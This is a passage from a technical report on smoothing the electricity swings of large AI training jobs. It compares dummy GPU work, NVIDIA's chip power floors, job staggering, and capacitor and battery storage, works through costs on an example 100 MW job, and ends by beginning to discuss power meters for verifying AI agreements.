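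Single timings are noisy, so Oracle averages many of them. In its example, each measurement consists of 100 tests, and the server waits at most 25 microseconds for each test. A measurement therefore takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. Two measurements are enough to detect a change, so the reaction time is about 5 milliseconds.

The test measures how busy the chip is, not its power draw, so Oracle checks the result against slower power readings. Each GPU needs its own monitoring thread on the server's processors, and the thresholds have to be set separately for each type of machine. Oracle shows nearly steady power on an artificial workload. It reports little loss of speed but gives no percentage.

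Google changed the compiler for its own AI chips, called TPUs. A compiler is software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Gan and Ranganathan explain that Google's compiler detects signs of an approaching power change, such as the flags that mark synchronization points. The system then balances the activity of the chip's main computing units around those points. Choukse and colleagues preferred live monitoring to a compiler-based method, but Google has more control over when each unit works because it designs both the chip and its compiler.

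In Google's test, power fluctuations fell by nearly half and chip temperature fluctuations fell from about 20°C to 10°C. Average power rose slightly, which suggests some of the added activity was wasted, although Gan and Ranganathan don't say how much. The same reduction in power fluctuations would cut the example job's swing to about 15 MW.

| Method | What controls the added activity | Slowdown | Reported effect |
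|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tool | Delays in its own instructions | Under 3% | Training pulses disappear in a region-scale cluster |
| Firefly | Activity counters | Under 5% | GPU power held at up to 100% of TDP |
| Oracle's heartbeat | Timing of a small test program | "Minimal" | Nearly steady power on an artificial workload |
| Google's compiler | Synchronization flags in the program | Under 1% | Fluctuations fall by nearly half |

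### What it costs

To fill the example job's dips completely, dummy work must add 30 MW for 0.3 seconds of every second, or 9 MW on average. The job's average draw rises from 91 to 100 MW, an increase of about 10%, and the extra energy comes to 216 megawatt-hours a day. In general, if dips take up a share *s* of the time and power falls by a fraction *d*, filling them increases energy use by

s × d / (1 − s × d)

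A 30% drop is at the low end of published measurements, and deeper dips cost much more to fill.

| Depth of the dip | Average draw before | Dummy work needed, on average | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (example job) | 91 MW | 9 MW | 10% |
| 50% | 85 MW | 15 MW | 18% |
| 80% | 76 MW | 24 MW | 32% |

Partial filling uses less energy. Keeping the example job within a 10 MW range takes only 6 MW of dummy work on average. Choukse and colleagues found a similar overhead when they simulated a floor at 90% of TDP on their recording of a real training job, which raised energy use by 10.5%. They simulated a chip feature, not Firefly, but they expect the two methods to use similar amounts of energy.

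Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the energy for dummy work at gigawatt scale costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Scaling up the example job tenfold gives a similar figure. The larger job would need 90 MW of dummy work, or 788,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost $47 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

The slowdown probably costs more than the electricity. Dylan Patel says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that power makes up less than 20% of the cost of a cluster, with most of the rest going on the chips. On that basis, 10% more energy raises the total cost by less than 2%, while a 5% slowdown raises the cost of the same training by about 5%. The slowdown also makes the job run for longer, so filling the dips would increase the example job's energy use by 15% for the same training, instead of 10%. This helps explain why developers work hard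 to save a few milliseconds even though they are willing to waste megawatts of power.

Longer interruptions take more energy to cover. If each of the example job's failures lasted a minute, filling a 77 MW drop every 27 minutes would use almost 3 MW on average, provided the dummy work kept running after the training stopped.

### Gradual starts and stops

Some methods waste less energy by changing when chips work. A useful job of lower priority could in principle replace the dummy work, but it would have to save its state each time training resumed and restore it at the next dip. Choukse and colleagues expect those delays to weaken the smoothing and slow the main job.

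Software can also spread out the start of a job. Choukse and colleagues suggest either raising the load on all GPUs together in small steps or starting the GPUs at different times. If power can rise by at most 10 MW per minute, the example job could add about 13,000 chips a minute. But a synchronous job can't begin its first iteration until every chip is ready, so the chips that start early would need dummy work while they wait.

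At the end of a run, the chips can use dummy work in the same way to lower power gradually. Going from 100 to 23 MW at the same rate would take about 5 megawatt-hours of dummy work, as much as filling the dips takes in 33 minutes. Oracle's listed methods include software for controlling such ramps, and Gan and Ranganathan say that Google may extend its compiler method to the start and end of jobs.

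### Coordinating several jobs

A site that runs several independent jobs can reduce the total swing by starting them at slightly different times. Suppose two jobs, each half the size of the example job, have the same one-second cycle. If one starts half a second after the other, their dips no longer coincide. The total then moves between 85 and 100 MW, so the swing is 15 MW instead of 30. The waves at 1 Hz cancel, but the waves at 2 Hz still line up and keep their full combined amplitude of 9.1 MW.

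When three equal jobs are staggered a third of a second apart, their total power stays at 90 MW and rises briefly to 100 MW three times a second. Both the 1 Hz and 2 Hz waves disappear. The chips do no extra work, and each job runs at its normal speed.

Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, developed a scheduler that chooses such delays automatically. For two waves of equal amplitude A and frequency f, with a starting phase difference φ, delaying one by *d* seconds gives a combined amplitude of

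A_total = √(2A² × (1 + cos(φ − 2π × f × d)))

If both waves have a frequency of 1 Hz and start together, a delay of half a second makes the amplitude zero.

The scheduler predicts the site's power over the next 30 seconds and identifies the strongest waves between 0.2 and 2 Hz. It then looks for job start times that weaken those waves, penalizing long waits. It repeats the calculation every half second as new jobs arrive. No job waits more than four seconds, and the scheduler never interrupts a job that is already running.

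Zhu and colleagues tested it in a simulated data center with an average load of about 15 MW. The site ran a mix of training jobs, whose power swung at close to 1 Hz, and fine-tuning jobs, whose power swung more slowly.

| Measure | Earliest possible start | Random delay | Coordinated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-square fluctuation, 0.2 to 2 Hz | 0.79 MW² | 0.26 MW² | 0.20 MW² |
| Standard deviation of power | 0.93 MW | 0.55 MW | 0.49 MW |
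| Largest swing | 4.7 MW | 3.5 MW | 3.2 MW |
| Average wait | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.2 s |

Compared with training jobs whose cycles were closely aligned, coordination reduced the mean-square fluctuation by 74%, which made the waves about half as high. Random delays alone reduced it by 67%. Unrelated jobs at a real site are unlikely to be so closely aligned, so the random case is probably closer to ordinary operation. Compared with that case, coordination reduced the standard deviation by only 10%.

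The offsets may not last either. If each iteration's length varies independently by 10%, as Ko and Zhu assume, a job with one-second iterations would typically be half a second off schedule after 25 iterations. The simulated jobs stayed usefully offset for several minutes, so their timing must have been steadier than that. Real jobs also restart after failures and would need a new offset each time.

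### Why one job can't stagger its own chips

Staggering is much less useful within a single synchronous job, because the all-reduce needs a result from every chip. Suppose half of the example job's chips start each iteration half a second late. The on-time chips finish computing after 0.7 seconds, but the exchange can't begin until the late chips finish at 1.2 seconds. Each iteration therefore takes 1.5 seconds instead of one, and the job loses a third of its speed.

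The power swing doesn't get smaller. All the chips still compute together for 0.2 seconds, drawing 100 MW, and exchange results together for 0.3 seconds, drawing 70 MW. In between, half of them wait and the job draws 85 MW. The cadence also falls to 0.67 Hz, within the range of the main Texas grid mode.

Choukse and colleagues ask developers to look for less synchronous training methods, including staggered schedules. For a single large job, that means changing how the model learns. Decoupled DiLoCo does this by letting groups of chips continue without waiting for one another.

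## How do GPUs limit their own power swings?

NVIDIA builds a form of dummy work into its newer chips. Its power smoothing feature, introduced with the GB200, keeps a chip's draw from falling below a set minimum, called a power floor, while a job is active. It also limits how fast power may rise and fall. NVIDIA says in its GB200 tuning guide, *Power and Thermals*, that when many chips start and stop together, the swings cause failures in the utility's equipment, in transformers and in a site's backup power supplies.

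According to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, the feature works only on Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, and later generations, so an operator with H100s can't use it. The example job would need newer chips, and about 55,000 of them would draw 100 MW at the per-chip power consumption of Meta's GB200 site.

### The settings

Choukse and colleagues describe four main settings, which an administrator stores on each GPU as a profile.

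| Setting | What it controls | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up rate | How fast power may rise towards the floor | Watts per second |
| Ramp-down rate | How fast power may fall from the floor | Watts per second |
| Power floor | The lowest draw while a job is active | Percentage of the maximum |
| Stop delay | How long the chip stays at the floor after work stops | Milliseconds |

Power may change freely between the floor and the ceiling. NVIDIA defines the floor as a percentage of the ceiling for the whole module, which includes the CPU mounted beside the GPU. With a ceiling of 1,000 watts and a floor of 50%, the module draws at least 500 watts.

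A data center operator can use the ramp rates to turn a grid limit into a chip setting. If the grid operator allows the example job's power to change by 10 MW per minute, each of its 55,000 chips may change by about 3 watts per second. NVIDIA's command-line tool displays the rates in milliwatts per second, but its programming interface takes them in watts per second, so copying a number from the tool to the interface without converting it would set a rate a thousand times too fast.

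Developers with administrator rights can change the settings from inside the machine, through its operating system. A cloud provider can change them from outside, through a separate management connection that works without access to the customer's software, so it doesn't need the customer's help as it would with Firefly. Administrators can also set overrides, which take precedence over the active profile.

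The GPU's power controller applies the floor using activity counters in the hardware, so it can react faster than Firefly and doesn't occupy the server's processors. When training draws less power than the floor, the controller makes the chip burn the difference as heat.

### One job from start to finish

For example, a chip with a maximum of 1,000 watts might draw 150 watts when idle and 700 watts while it exchanges results. An administrator might set the floor to 90%, both ramp rates to 100 watts per second and the stop delay to 10 seconds.

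| Stage | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Jumps from 150 to 1,000 W | Climbs from 150 to 900 W in 7.5 s, then moves freely up to 1,000 W |
| Computing | 1,000 W | 1,000 W |
| Exchanging results | 700 W | 900 W |
| Four-second checkpoint | 150 W | 900 W |
| First 10 s after the end | 150 W | 900 W |
| Next 7.5 s | 150 W | Falls steadily from 900 to 150 W |

The first iterations run below full speed because the chip can't yet draw the power it needs. During steady running, it burns 200 watts in each exchange. The checkpoint ends before the stop delay runs out, so the chip burns 750 watts for four seconds and then returns to work at once. When the job ends, the power controller can't distinguish this permanent pause from a temporary one, so it holds the power floor for the full 10 seconds before starting to lower it.

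If a chip waits a minute for its job to restart, its power falls all the way to idle and then has to climb again. A stop delay of 60 seconds would avoid this. Across 55,000 chips, it would use about half a megawatt-hour more electricity, which costs roughly $30 at $60 per megawatt-hour, and would save perhaps four seconds of work per chip, or 60 hours of GPU time in total. On those numbers, the time saved is worth more than the electricity, though the longer delay also adds to the wear on the chip.

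All the chips in a synchronous job need the same ramp settings, because a chip with a slower ramp-up would become a straggler.

### Two tests of the floor

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200 hardware with an artificial square-wave workload that switched all the GPUs between high and low activity. They set the floor at 65% of TDP, or 780 watts for a chip rated at 1,200. The recorded power shows the programmed ramp-up, a steady phase that stays above the floor, the stop delay and the ramp-down.

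This is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but it provides little evidence about training, as Choukse and colleagues point out. The floor was also low. The example job never falls below 70 MW, so a floor at 65% would not change its dips. It would act only when the job stalled, started or stopped.

To test a more realistic pattern, they used StratoSim, Microsoft's power simulator, to apply a floor at 90% of TDP to their production trace. This increased energy use by 10.5%.

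That percentage depends heavily on the shape of the trace. Dips 80% deep would produce it if they filled about 13% of the time. If they filled 30%, the same floor would raise energy use by 28%. The trace also came from H100s, which don't have the feature, and newer chips may have steeper swings. Neither test was a real training run on chips with the floor switched on, so the effect on training speed is still unknown. In their summary table, Choukse and colleagues rate the feature's performance as medium, the same as Firefly's.

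### What a 90% floor does for the example job

The GB200's power floor can be set to at most 90% of TDP. If that holds the example job's total draw at 90 MW during each exchange, the dip shrinks from 30 to 10 MW. The chips draw an extra 20 MW for 0.3 seconds of every second, which raises the job's average draw from 91 to 97 MW, or by 6.6%, and uses an extra 144 megawatt-hours a day.

The 1 Hz wave shrinks in proportion, from 15.5 to 5.2 MW. The job would then just fit within a 10 MW range but slightly exceed a cap of 5 MW per spectral line.

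However, Choukse and colleagues write that the feature can't keep a job of the same size, 100 MW, within a 10 MW range. They note that GPUs briefly exceed their TDP when work resumes, and that the lowest limit an operator can set on these peaks is 1.1 times TDP. A chip's power can therefore still vary by 20% of TDP, from 90% to 110%.

Whether they are right depends on where the grid operator measures, since the rack's power supplies normally absorb these peaks. GPUs also account for only part of the load. If they draw 70 MW of the example job's 100 MW and everything else is constant, a 90% floor leaves a range of 14 MW with the peaks and 7 MW without them. The facility can therefore meet the 10 MW limit at its meter if the power supplies absorb the peaks. If they don't, or if the limit is tighter, Choukse and colleagues suggest adding a tool like Firefly, which isn't bound by the 90% limit.

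### Wear

Burning power this way wears out the circuitry that drives the feature. NVIDIA's software reports that circuitry's remaining lifetime as a percentage. According to Choukse and colleagues, the rate of wear depends on how often the chip uses the feature and how much extra energy it burns. They call the expected lifetime reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically stays in service, but say only real use will show how long the circuitry lasts.

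The example job would be a hard test of it, because each chip would go through nearly 158 million dips over five years of continuous running. A lower floor would reduce the energy burned in each dip, and with a floor below 70%, the burner would run only during stalls and stops.

### A ceiling instead of a floor

An operator can also shrink the swings by lowering each chip's power limit. This wastes no energy, but it slows the computing phase. Ardestani and colleagues simulated the effect on large pretraining jobs before Meta installed its GB200s. Lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cut power by 17% and performance by 5%, while lowering it to 900 watts cut power by 25% and performance by 12%.

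To stay within a 10 MW range without a floor, the example job would have to compute at 80 MW instead of 100 MW. By Meta's figures, that would reduce its speed by 5% to 12%. A 90 MW floor would instead increase its energy use by 6.6%. Since electricity is a small part of the cost of a cluster, the floor is probably cheaper for a site that already has its chips.

When a site is still being planned, a lower power limit per GPU makes room for more GPUs, which is why Meta lowered its limit. Its planners calculated that the same 150 MW could supply 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts or 86,000 at 960 watts, and that the larger group would do about 11% more work. Somewhat smaller power swings were a by-product. If every GPU fell to 200 watts while waiting, the total swing would be 74 MW with the smaller group and 65 MW with the larger one. Meta later raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring how much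 power the racks actually used.

Ardestani and colleagues also used the same method to choose power limits for AMD's GPUs and Meta's own AI chips. Like power limits, Google's compiler needs no burner, because it evens out activity within the program itself.

Meta also adjusts the limits while jobs are running, with a system called Dimmer. When a piece of power equipment nears 97% of its capacity, Dimmer lowers the limit on the GPUs that equipment supplies. This protects circuit breakers from overload, but the swings continue because Dimmer averages power over seven seconds and can't respond to individual dips in a job with one-second iterations.

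### The GB300

Using a power floor to fill every dip wastes energy when the pauses last only a few tenths of a second. For the GB300, NVIDIA instead uses capacitors in the power supplies to smooth rapid fluctuations during steady running, while the chips limit power swings at the beginning and end of a job.

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes how the chips' power is controlled at the start and end of a workload. At the start, the power controller caps each GPU's draw and raises the cap step by step, at a rate the grid can follow. At the end, driver software watches a running average of the GPU's power. When the average drops to idle levels, the software switches on the burner, which holds power constant for a time. The burner switches off instantly if work resumes; otherwise, it lowers power gradually and then stops.

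The Chinese edition of the article, NVIDIA's *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*, labels four settings that users can adjust: a floor for when the GPU is active, another for when it is idle, the idle time before ramp-down, and the ramp-down rate. NVIDIA's documentation for its command-line tool has what appear to be the same two floors, called secondary and primary. The secondary floor applies during active work. The chip changes to the primary floor when its average power over a chosen period falls below

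secondary floor + offset

where the administrator sets the offset in watts. NVIDIA also fixes a minimum for this switching point, so that nobody can set it too low by accident.

The averaging period affects whether the burner reacts to brief dips and how soon it comes on when a job stops. If the secondary floor is 200 watts and the offset is 100, the switch happens at 300 watts. A job with deep dips might repeatedly draw 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and then 200 watts for 0.3 seconds. If the chip averages over a tenth of a second, the average drops below 300 watts in every dip, and the burner comes on about 90 milliseconds after the dip begins. If the chip averages over a full second, the average stays at 760 watts and the burner stays off. But when the job stops, averaging over a full second delays the burner by about 0.9 seconds. Until then the capacitors have to buffer the drop, and if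 they are too small, it reaches the grid.

With a long averaging period, the chip burns little or no extra power during normal iterations. This saves energy and presumably spares the circuitry, but it means relying on the capacitors.

### Vera Rubin

In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues argued that chips and energy storage should exchange information about how much charge the storage has left. In its 2026 description of the next-generation Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA says that the GPUs do this by continuously monitoring the charge of the capacitors, which they use to flatten the rack's power more efficiently.

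Information about the capacitors' charge helps GPUs avoid burning power unnecessarily during a long dip in their workload. If the capacitors are nearly full, they can't take in much more energy, so the GPUs have to burn power to keep the rack's draw steady. If the capacitors are half empty, the GPUs can leave the burner off and let them charge. Without information about the charge, the GPUs would have to burn power in both cases or risk a visible drop when the capacitors are nearly full.

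NVIDIA says that the system reduces peak current by up to 25% and makes the power drawn from the grid vary much less from minute to minute. But Vera Rubin racks also have larger capacitors than the GB300, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement comes from the new control. NVIDIA expected to ship the racks in the second half of 2026. Its command-line tool now reports whether smoothing based on the state of charge is on.

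### How many sites use these features?

There is little public evidence that operators have switched the features on. Administrators can turn power smoothing on or off, so a site full of GB200s does not necessarily use it. Choukse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that power smoothing was readily available and much more reliable at scale than software, but they described its use in training as something for the coming years.

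Meta's GB200 site, the only large one with a published account, relies on dummy work in software instead. Ardestani and colleagues don't discuss the power floor built into the same chips. Their tool brings power to only about 78% of the 1,020-watt limit, so the built-in floor could in principle have held it higher. Meta may have wanted to avoid the wear, or preferred a method that also works on other companies' chips.

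Older hardware limits adoption too. One commentator told Utility Dive that the GB300's solution works only on NVIDIA's high-end systems, and called it a significant but not transformative refinement. Operators also have little incentive to pay for the extra energy where the grid operator sets no limit on swings, which is still the case under NERC's draft standards. A company that runs its own gas turbines has more incentive, because the swings put its own equipment at risk.

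## How do capacitors and batteries absorb the swings?

Dummy work and power floors waste electricity to fill each dip, but storage can avoid most of that waste. A capacitor or battery charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute, which keeps the draw from the grid close to the job's average. With enough storage, the example job would draw a steady 91 MW, so a site with a 100 MW supply could run almost 10% more chips.

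### How much storage the example job needs

Holding the draw at 91 MW takes only 1.75 kilowatt-hours of storage, or 6.3 megajoules (MJ), to absorb the 21 MW surplus in each dip. For any load that alternates regularly between two levels, the energy per cycle is

E = ΔP × s × (1 − s) × T

where ΔP is the swing, s is the share of time spent in the dip and T is the length of the cycle. Slow cycles therefore need more storage than fast ones. If the example job took ten seconds over each iteration, with the same proportions, it would need 63 MJ.

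Smoothing a stall takes far more storage. If the job's draw falls from 91 to 30 MW for 30 seconds, the storage has to absorb the 61 MW difference, which comes to 1,830 MJ, or about 510 kilowatt-hours. The end of a run takes even more. If the grid operator allows a change of 10 MW per minute, lowering the grid draw from 91 to 23 MW takes nearly seven minutes, and the storage absorbs 3.9 megawatt-hours.

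| Event | Energy to store | Multiple of one iteration | Best suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One iteration | 1.75 kWh | 1 | Capacitors |
| 30-second stall at 30 MW | 510 kWh | 290 | Batteries |
| End of a run, at 10 MW per minute | 3,900 kWh | 2,200 | Gradual ramp by the chips |

Capacitors store energy in an electric field, so they can charge within milliseconds, but they hold little energy for their size. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, notes that supercapacitors, a type with higher capacity, barely degrade under very frequent cycling but can't sustain their output for minutes.

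Batteries store energy chemically. They hold much more than capacitors but charge and discharge more slowly. A battery that could take in at most 2.4 times its capacity per hour would need a capacity of nearly 9 megawatt-hours to absorb 21 MW. Each of the example job's dips would fill only one five-thousandth of that capacity.

### Where to put it

Storage protects the equipment between itself and the grid. Everything between the storage and the chips still carries the full swing.

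| Location | What it protects | What still carries the swings |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The rack's power supplies and everything above them | Converters beside the chips |
| Rack | Panels, switchboards, backup power systems and transformers | Wiring and servers inside the rack |
| Row | Switchboards and transformers that feed the row | The racks and the conductors between them |
| Site | The grid | Nearly all of the site's own electrical equipment |

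Choukse and colleagues prefer to put the storage in each rack. The swings of a synchronous job don't cancel between racks, so shared storage for a whole building would have to be as large as all the rack units combined. If the storage in one rack fails, the site's total power hardly changes. Racks also already contain equipment to convert alternating current to the direct current that capacitors and batteries use.

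Jensen and colleagues also see a financial advantage in rack storage, because a company can buy it with each new rack but has to size a site battery for the expected peak load from the start. A central battery is also a single point of failure, since a fault in it could expose the grid to the whole swing.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), another review, calls rack storage the most developed device-level option. However, capacitors in a rack can't cover swings that last minutes, the extra electronics can fail in new ways, and the cost rises with every rack.

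### Capacitors in NVIDIA's racks

NVIDIA puts electrolytic capacitors in the power supplies of its GB300 racks, where they take up about half the volume. They store 65 joules per GPU, or 3.6 MJ across the 55,000 newer chips that the example job would need. That is 57% of the energy in one iteration. With ideal control, the capacitors would reduce the job's swing from 30 to 13 MW. Limiting the swing to 10 MW would take about 76 joules per chip.

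The real reduction may be smaller because a capacitor's voltage falls as it discharges, so a power supply normally can't use all the stored energy. NVIDIA doesn't say what share is usable.

Jensen and colleagues write that the GB300's capacitors cover only events of up to about 60 milliseconds. That limit fits a very deep dip, since 65 joules would supply about 1,100 watts for 60 milliseconds. In the example job, each chip's share of the surplus is only 380 watts, so the capacitors would take about 170 milliseconds to fill, a little over half the length of the dip.

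NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in a GB200 rack that was training a language model. Peak draw from the grid fell by 30%, and the rapid fluctuations largely disappeared. Smoothing can't push the peak below the average, so the rack's average draw must have been at most about 70% of its old peak. The example job's peak could fall by only 9%, so the test load must have had deeper or longer dips, or brief surges that raised its old peak. NVIDIA measured this on one rack, not a whole data center.

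NVIDIA's later Vera Rubin racks store 400 joules per GPU. For the same number of chips, that is 22 MJ, more than three times what one iteration of the example job needs. NVIDIA says the design removes the need for massive battery packs. But in a stall at 30 MW, these capacitors would be full in less than 0.4 seconds, and the chips would have to burn power for the rest of the stall.

NVIDIA's plans for larger sites still include batteries. In the 800-volt direct-current system NVIDIA is developing, capacitors near the racks handle fluctuations lasting milliseconds to seconds, while site batteries cover the start and end of jobs and the switch to backup generators. NVIDIA aims to keep the storage in or near the racks to a minimum, according to its white paper *800 VDC Architecture*.

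Full-scale production of these data centers should begin in 2027, alongside NVIDIA's Kyber racks. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* forecasts that in the same year a central power unit will supply whole rows, with up to 2 MW per row. Some 800-volt designs move the power equipment into a separate rack, which, according to the Uptime Institute, leaves room for capacitors or supercapacitors that could cover up to a few seconds. Vendors may also offer batteries that last tens of seconds, but lithium-ion cells bring a fire risk.

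### Batteries at Memphis

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis is the best-known example of large batteries at a training site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that xAI chose Tesla's Megapacks, which are lithium-ion batteries in containers, as its answer to load fluctuations. In May 2025 BigDATAwire (2025) reported figures from the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association: 150 MW of supply from the grid and another 150 MW of Megapacks.

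The chamber described the batteries as backup for outages and periods of high demand. In a post quoted in Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025), xAI described the batteries delivered to its second Memphis site as being for "utility-scale and commercial energy storage". Neither statement mentions smoothing, although Bloomberg also linked the batteries to strain on the site's gas turbines. Without power traces from before and after the installation, nobody outside the company can tell how much the batteries reduce the swings.

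The 150 MW figure is the maximum rate at which the batteries can deliver energy. If they are the two-hour type that Tesla has presented to grid operators, they store about 300 megawatt-hours. Starting empty, they could absorb almost 600 of the example job's 30-second stalls before they had to discharge. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2024 price range of $38 million to $80 million for a 100 MW battery of this type. At the same price per megawatt, 150 MW would cost $57 million to $120 million.

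Tesla argues that banks of capacitors can't smooth a load over several seconds, while batteries can respond over periods from milliseconds to minutes. Tesla sells the batteries, but the energy figures support its argument about stalls. The example job's one-second iterations, though, would leave most of a battery's capacity unused.

### Can the controls keep up?

Storage has to respond at the right moment. If it keeps discharging after a dip has begun, it makes the dip deeper.

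You et al. simulated a 50 MW data center with a 30 MW battery and a 15 MW supercapacitor. The supercapacitor stored less than 1% as much energy as the battery (0.05 MWh against 7 MWh) but responded much faster, with a time constant of 0.015 seconds instead of 0.25. A battery with that lag, set to mirror the example job's load, would reduce the 15.5 MW wave at 1 Hz only to about 13 MW, while the supercapacitor's response time would reduce it to 1.5 MW.

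In the simulation by You et al., a battery alone left large spikes whenever the workload changed phase. Assigning slow variations to the battery and fast ones to the supercapacitor left a typical deviation (the root mean square) of 1.36 MW. A neural network that adjusted both devices in advance reduced this to 0.32 MW.

They also placed seven of these data centers on a model of the northeastern grid. With the full system at every site, the frequency swing at the worst-affected generator fell 91%, from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz. In a more detailed model of the generators, the reduction was 81%. However, the neural network received a perfect forecast of the load for the next 0.64 seconds. A real controller might predict regular iterations well but couldn't foresee a failed chip.

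*Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 300 MW battery energy storage system (BESS) at a data center site. A meter measures the current that the training load draws, and the battery supplies a matching current. The measurement takes 9 to 11 milliseconds to reach the battery, and this delay makes the smoothing fail. The delay is only about 1% of a one-second training iteration, but the controller copies the alternating current itself, which completes 60 cycles per second. In 10 milliseconds the current advances 0.6 of a cycle, so the battery's output no longer matches the load.

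Lyu and colleagues corrected for the delay by predicting how far the current would move during it. On a load profile based on Choukse and colleagues' recording, the correction reduced the largest swing from 375 to 47 MW and the highest ramp rate from 372 to 21 MW per second. With a delay of about 20 milliseconds, the largest swing still fell by 80%.

The correction also had the side effect of increasing fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz by 24% and those between 30 and 60 Hz almost tenfold. These were a small part of the load's variation, but turbine shafts can have natural frequencies in that range. The 10 to 30 Hz fluctuations shrank with two other load profiles, so an operator would need to test the controls on its own jobs.

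There is less evidence from real sites. Lyu and colleagues cite a battery manufacturer's deployment that reduced power variability by 70%.

### A prototype in hardware

*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a physical system, though only a 10-kilowatt one. The system is a version of EasyRider, the rack power supply that the same Stanford group described in April 2026, and its parts cost about $3,500.

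Capacitors and coils filter out the fastest fluctuations, and a battery handles the slower ones. Rack monitoring software can take up to a second to report a change, so the group controlled the battery with analog circuits that measure the current directly.

When the rack's draw falls by 8 kilowatts, the battery immediately starts charging at 8 kilowatts. The charging power then shrinks by about 10% per second, and the draw from the grid falls by the same amount. The grid draw has fallen by 63% of the 8 kilowatts after 10 seconds and by 95% after 30 seconds. In the tests, the grid draw never changed by more than 10% of the rated power per second.

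Scaled up to the example job, this design would reduce the 1 Hz wave about 63-fold, from 15.5 to 0.25 MW. Combining two of the group's formulas gives the minimum storage for a maximum ramp rate R:

E = (P_max − P_idle)² / R

For a swing between 100 and 23 MW, limiting the change in power draw to 10 MW per second requires 165 kilowatt-hours of storage. A limit of 10 MW per minute requires 60 times as much, or 9.9 megawatt-hours. Both figures are twice what a straight ramp would need, because the draw changes more slowly as it approaches its final level.

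### Losses and wear

Storage loses some energy each time it charges and discharges. If 90% of the energy comes back, the example job would lose about 0.6 MW on average, or 0.7% of its draw, while filling the dips with dummy work would take 9 MW. Losses in the surrounding electronics can be just as large. If each rack's whole supply passed through a converter that lost 1%, the job would lose another 0.9 MW.

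Jensen and colleagues measured a saving of 19% over dummy work, but they used a server with two old Titan X GPUs. The dummy work also needed a 41-second warm-up, which would make almost no difference over a run of several weeks.

Losses and small control errors also shift a battery's charge over time. In a few hours, the prototype's battery drifted to 62% full. A separate program used tiny currents to bring it back to 50% in about 20 minutes. Without that correction, the battery would eventually become too full to absorb power at the next drop in demand.

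Estimates of battery life vary widely. Jensen and colleagues used an aging model to predict that a battery would last about 60 years on an H100 trace and about ten years on a trace with deeper, more frequent swings. Some operators have reportedly replaced batteries within months or weeks.

The size of the battery may explain much of the difference. The prototype's battery could run its load for 44 minutes, and smoothing used less than 1% of its capacity. For the example job, a battery sized in the same proportion to the load would hold 74 megawatt-hours and use the equivalent of two full charges a day, compared with 18 for a five-minute backup battery. The long lifetimes are still predictions, and the group calls for more experiments.

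### Why combine the methods?

Choukse and colleagues compared dummy work, chip power floors and rack storage. The table adds figures for the example job to their ratings.

| | Dummy work | Chip power floor | Rack storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy | 10% to fill the dips completely | 6.6% with a 90% floor | About 1%, depending on losses |
| Equipment cost | No new equipment, but uses processor capacity | Low, built into newer chips | High, about $35 million at the prototype's cost per watt |
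| Slowdown | Under 3% to under 5% | Not measured in a real training run | Little or none expected |
| Ability to meet the tightest limits | High, can hold a chip at 100% of TDP | Medium, leaves a range of at least 20% of TDP at the chip | High, until the storage is full or empty |

Storage is hard to justify by its electricity savings alone. Filling the example job's dips with dummy work would cost about $4.7 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, so $35 million of storage would take more than seven years to pay for itself. Storage is easier to justify when the slowdown is also counted. The job's racks would cost about $2.8 billion at the $3.7 million per 72-GPU rack that Jensen and colleagues cite, so losing 3% of their output would be like leaving $85 million of equipment idle.

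Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage for the regular swings and having the chips control the power ramps at the start and end of each job. The chips would also take over when the storage runs out. Dips occur every second, so filling them with dummy work would waste a lot of energy. Ramps are rare, so storage large enough for them would sit almost unused. Ending the example job gradually with dummy work uses about 5 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $300.

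Having the chips burn power during stalls is also fairly cheap. At about $30 for each 30-second stall and one stall every 27 minutes, the electricity would cost about $600,000 a year, far less than a large battery bought only for that purpose. But chips can't burn power when a fault has shut down their racks. For the largest sites, Choukse and colleagues suggest adding site batteries as well.

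## Can a power trace show that a facility is training a model?

A power trace can show that something in a facility runs on a regular, training-like cycle. In simulations, this cycle was enough to distinguish synchronous training from ordinary inference almost every time. But other workloads can produce the same cycle, and the total metered energy only loosely limits how much computing could have taken place.

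### Why use a meter outside the chips?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that would keep a signed log of everything they run, which would give a verifier the clearest view. But the verifier would have to trust hardware that the other side owns and may have designed. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading chip makers, and companies usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

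A power meter on the supply cable avoids most of these problems. Inspectors can add one to an existing site, and its designers can concentrate on security because the meter doesn't also have to run AI models. The operator would still worry about hidden spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that both sides have checked, with inspectors reading the records on site under supervision. The verifier would use casings that reveal tampering and have to confirm that all the site's electricity passes through the meters.

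A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring every chip separately would be more precise, but might take millions of sensors and changes to the servers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds off-chip checks of some kind in four of them.

### The first proposals

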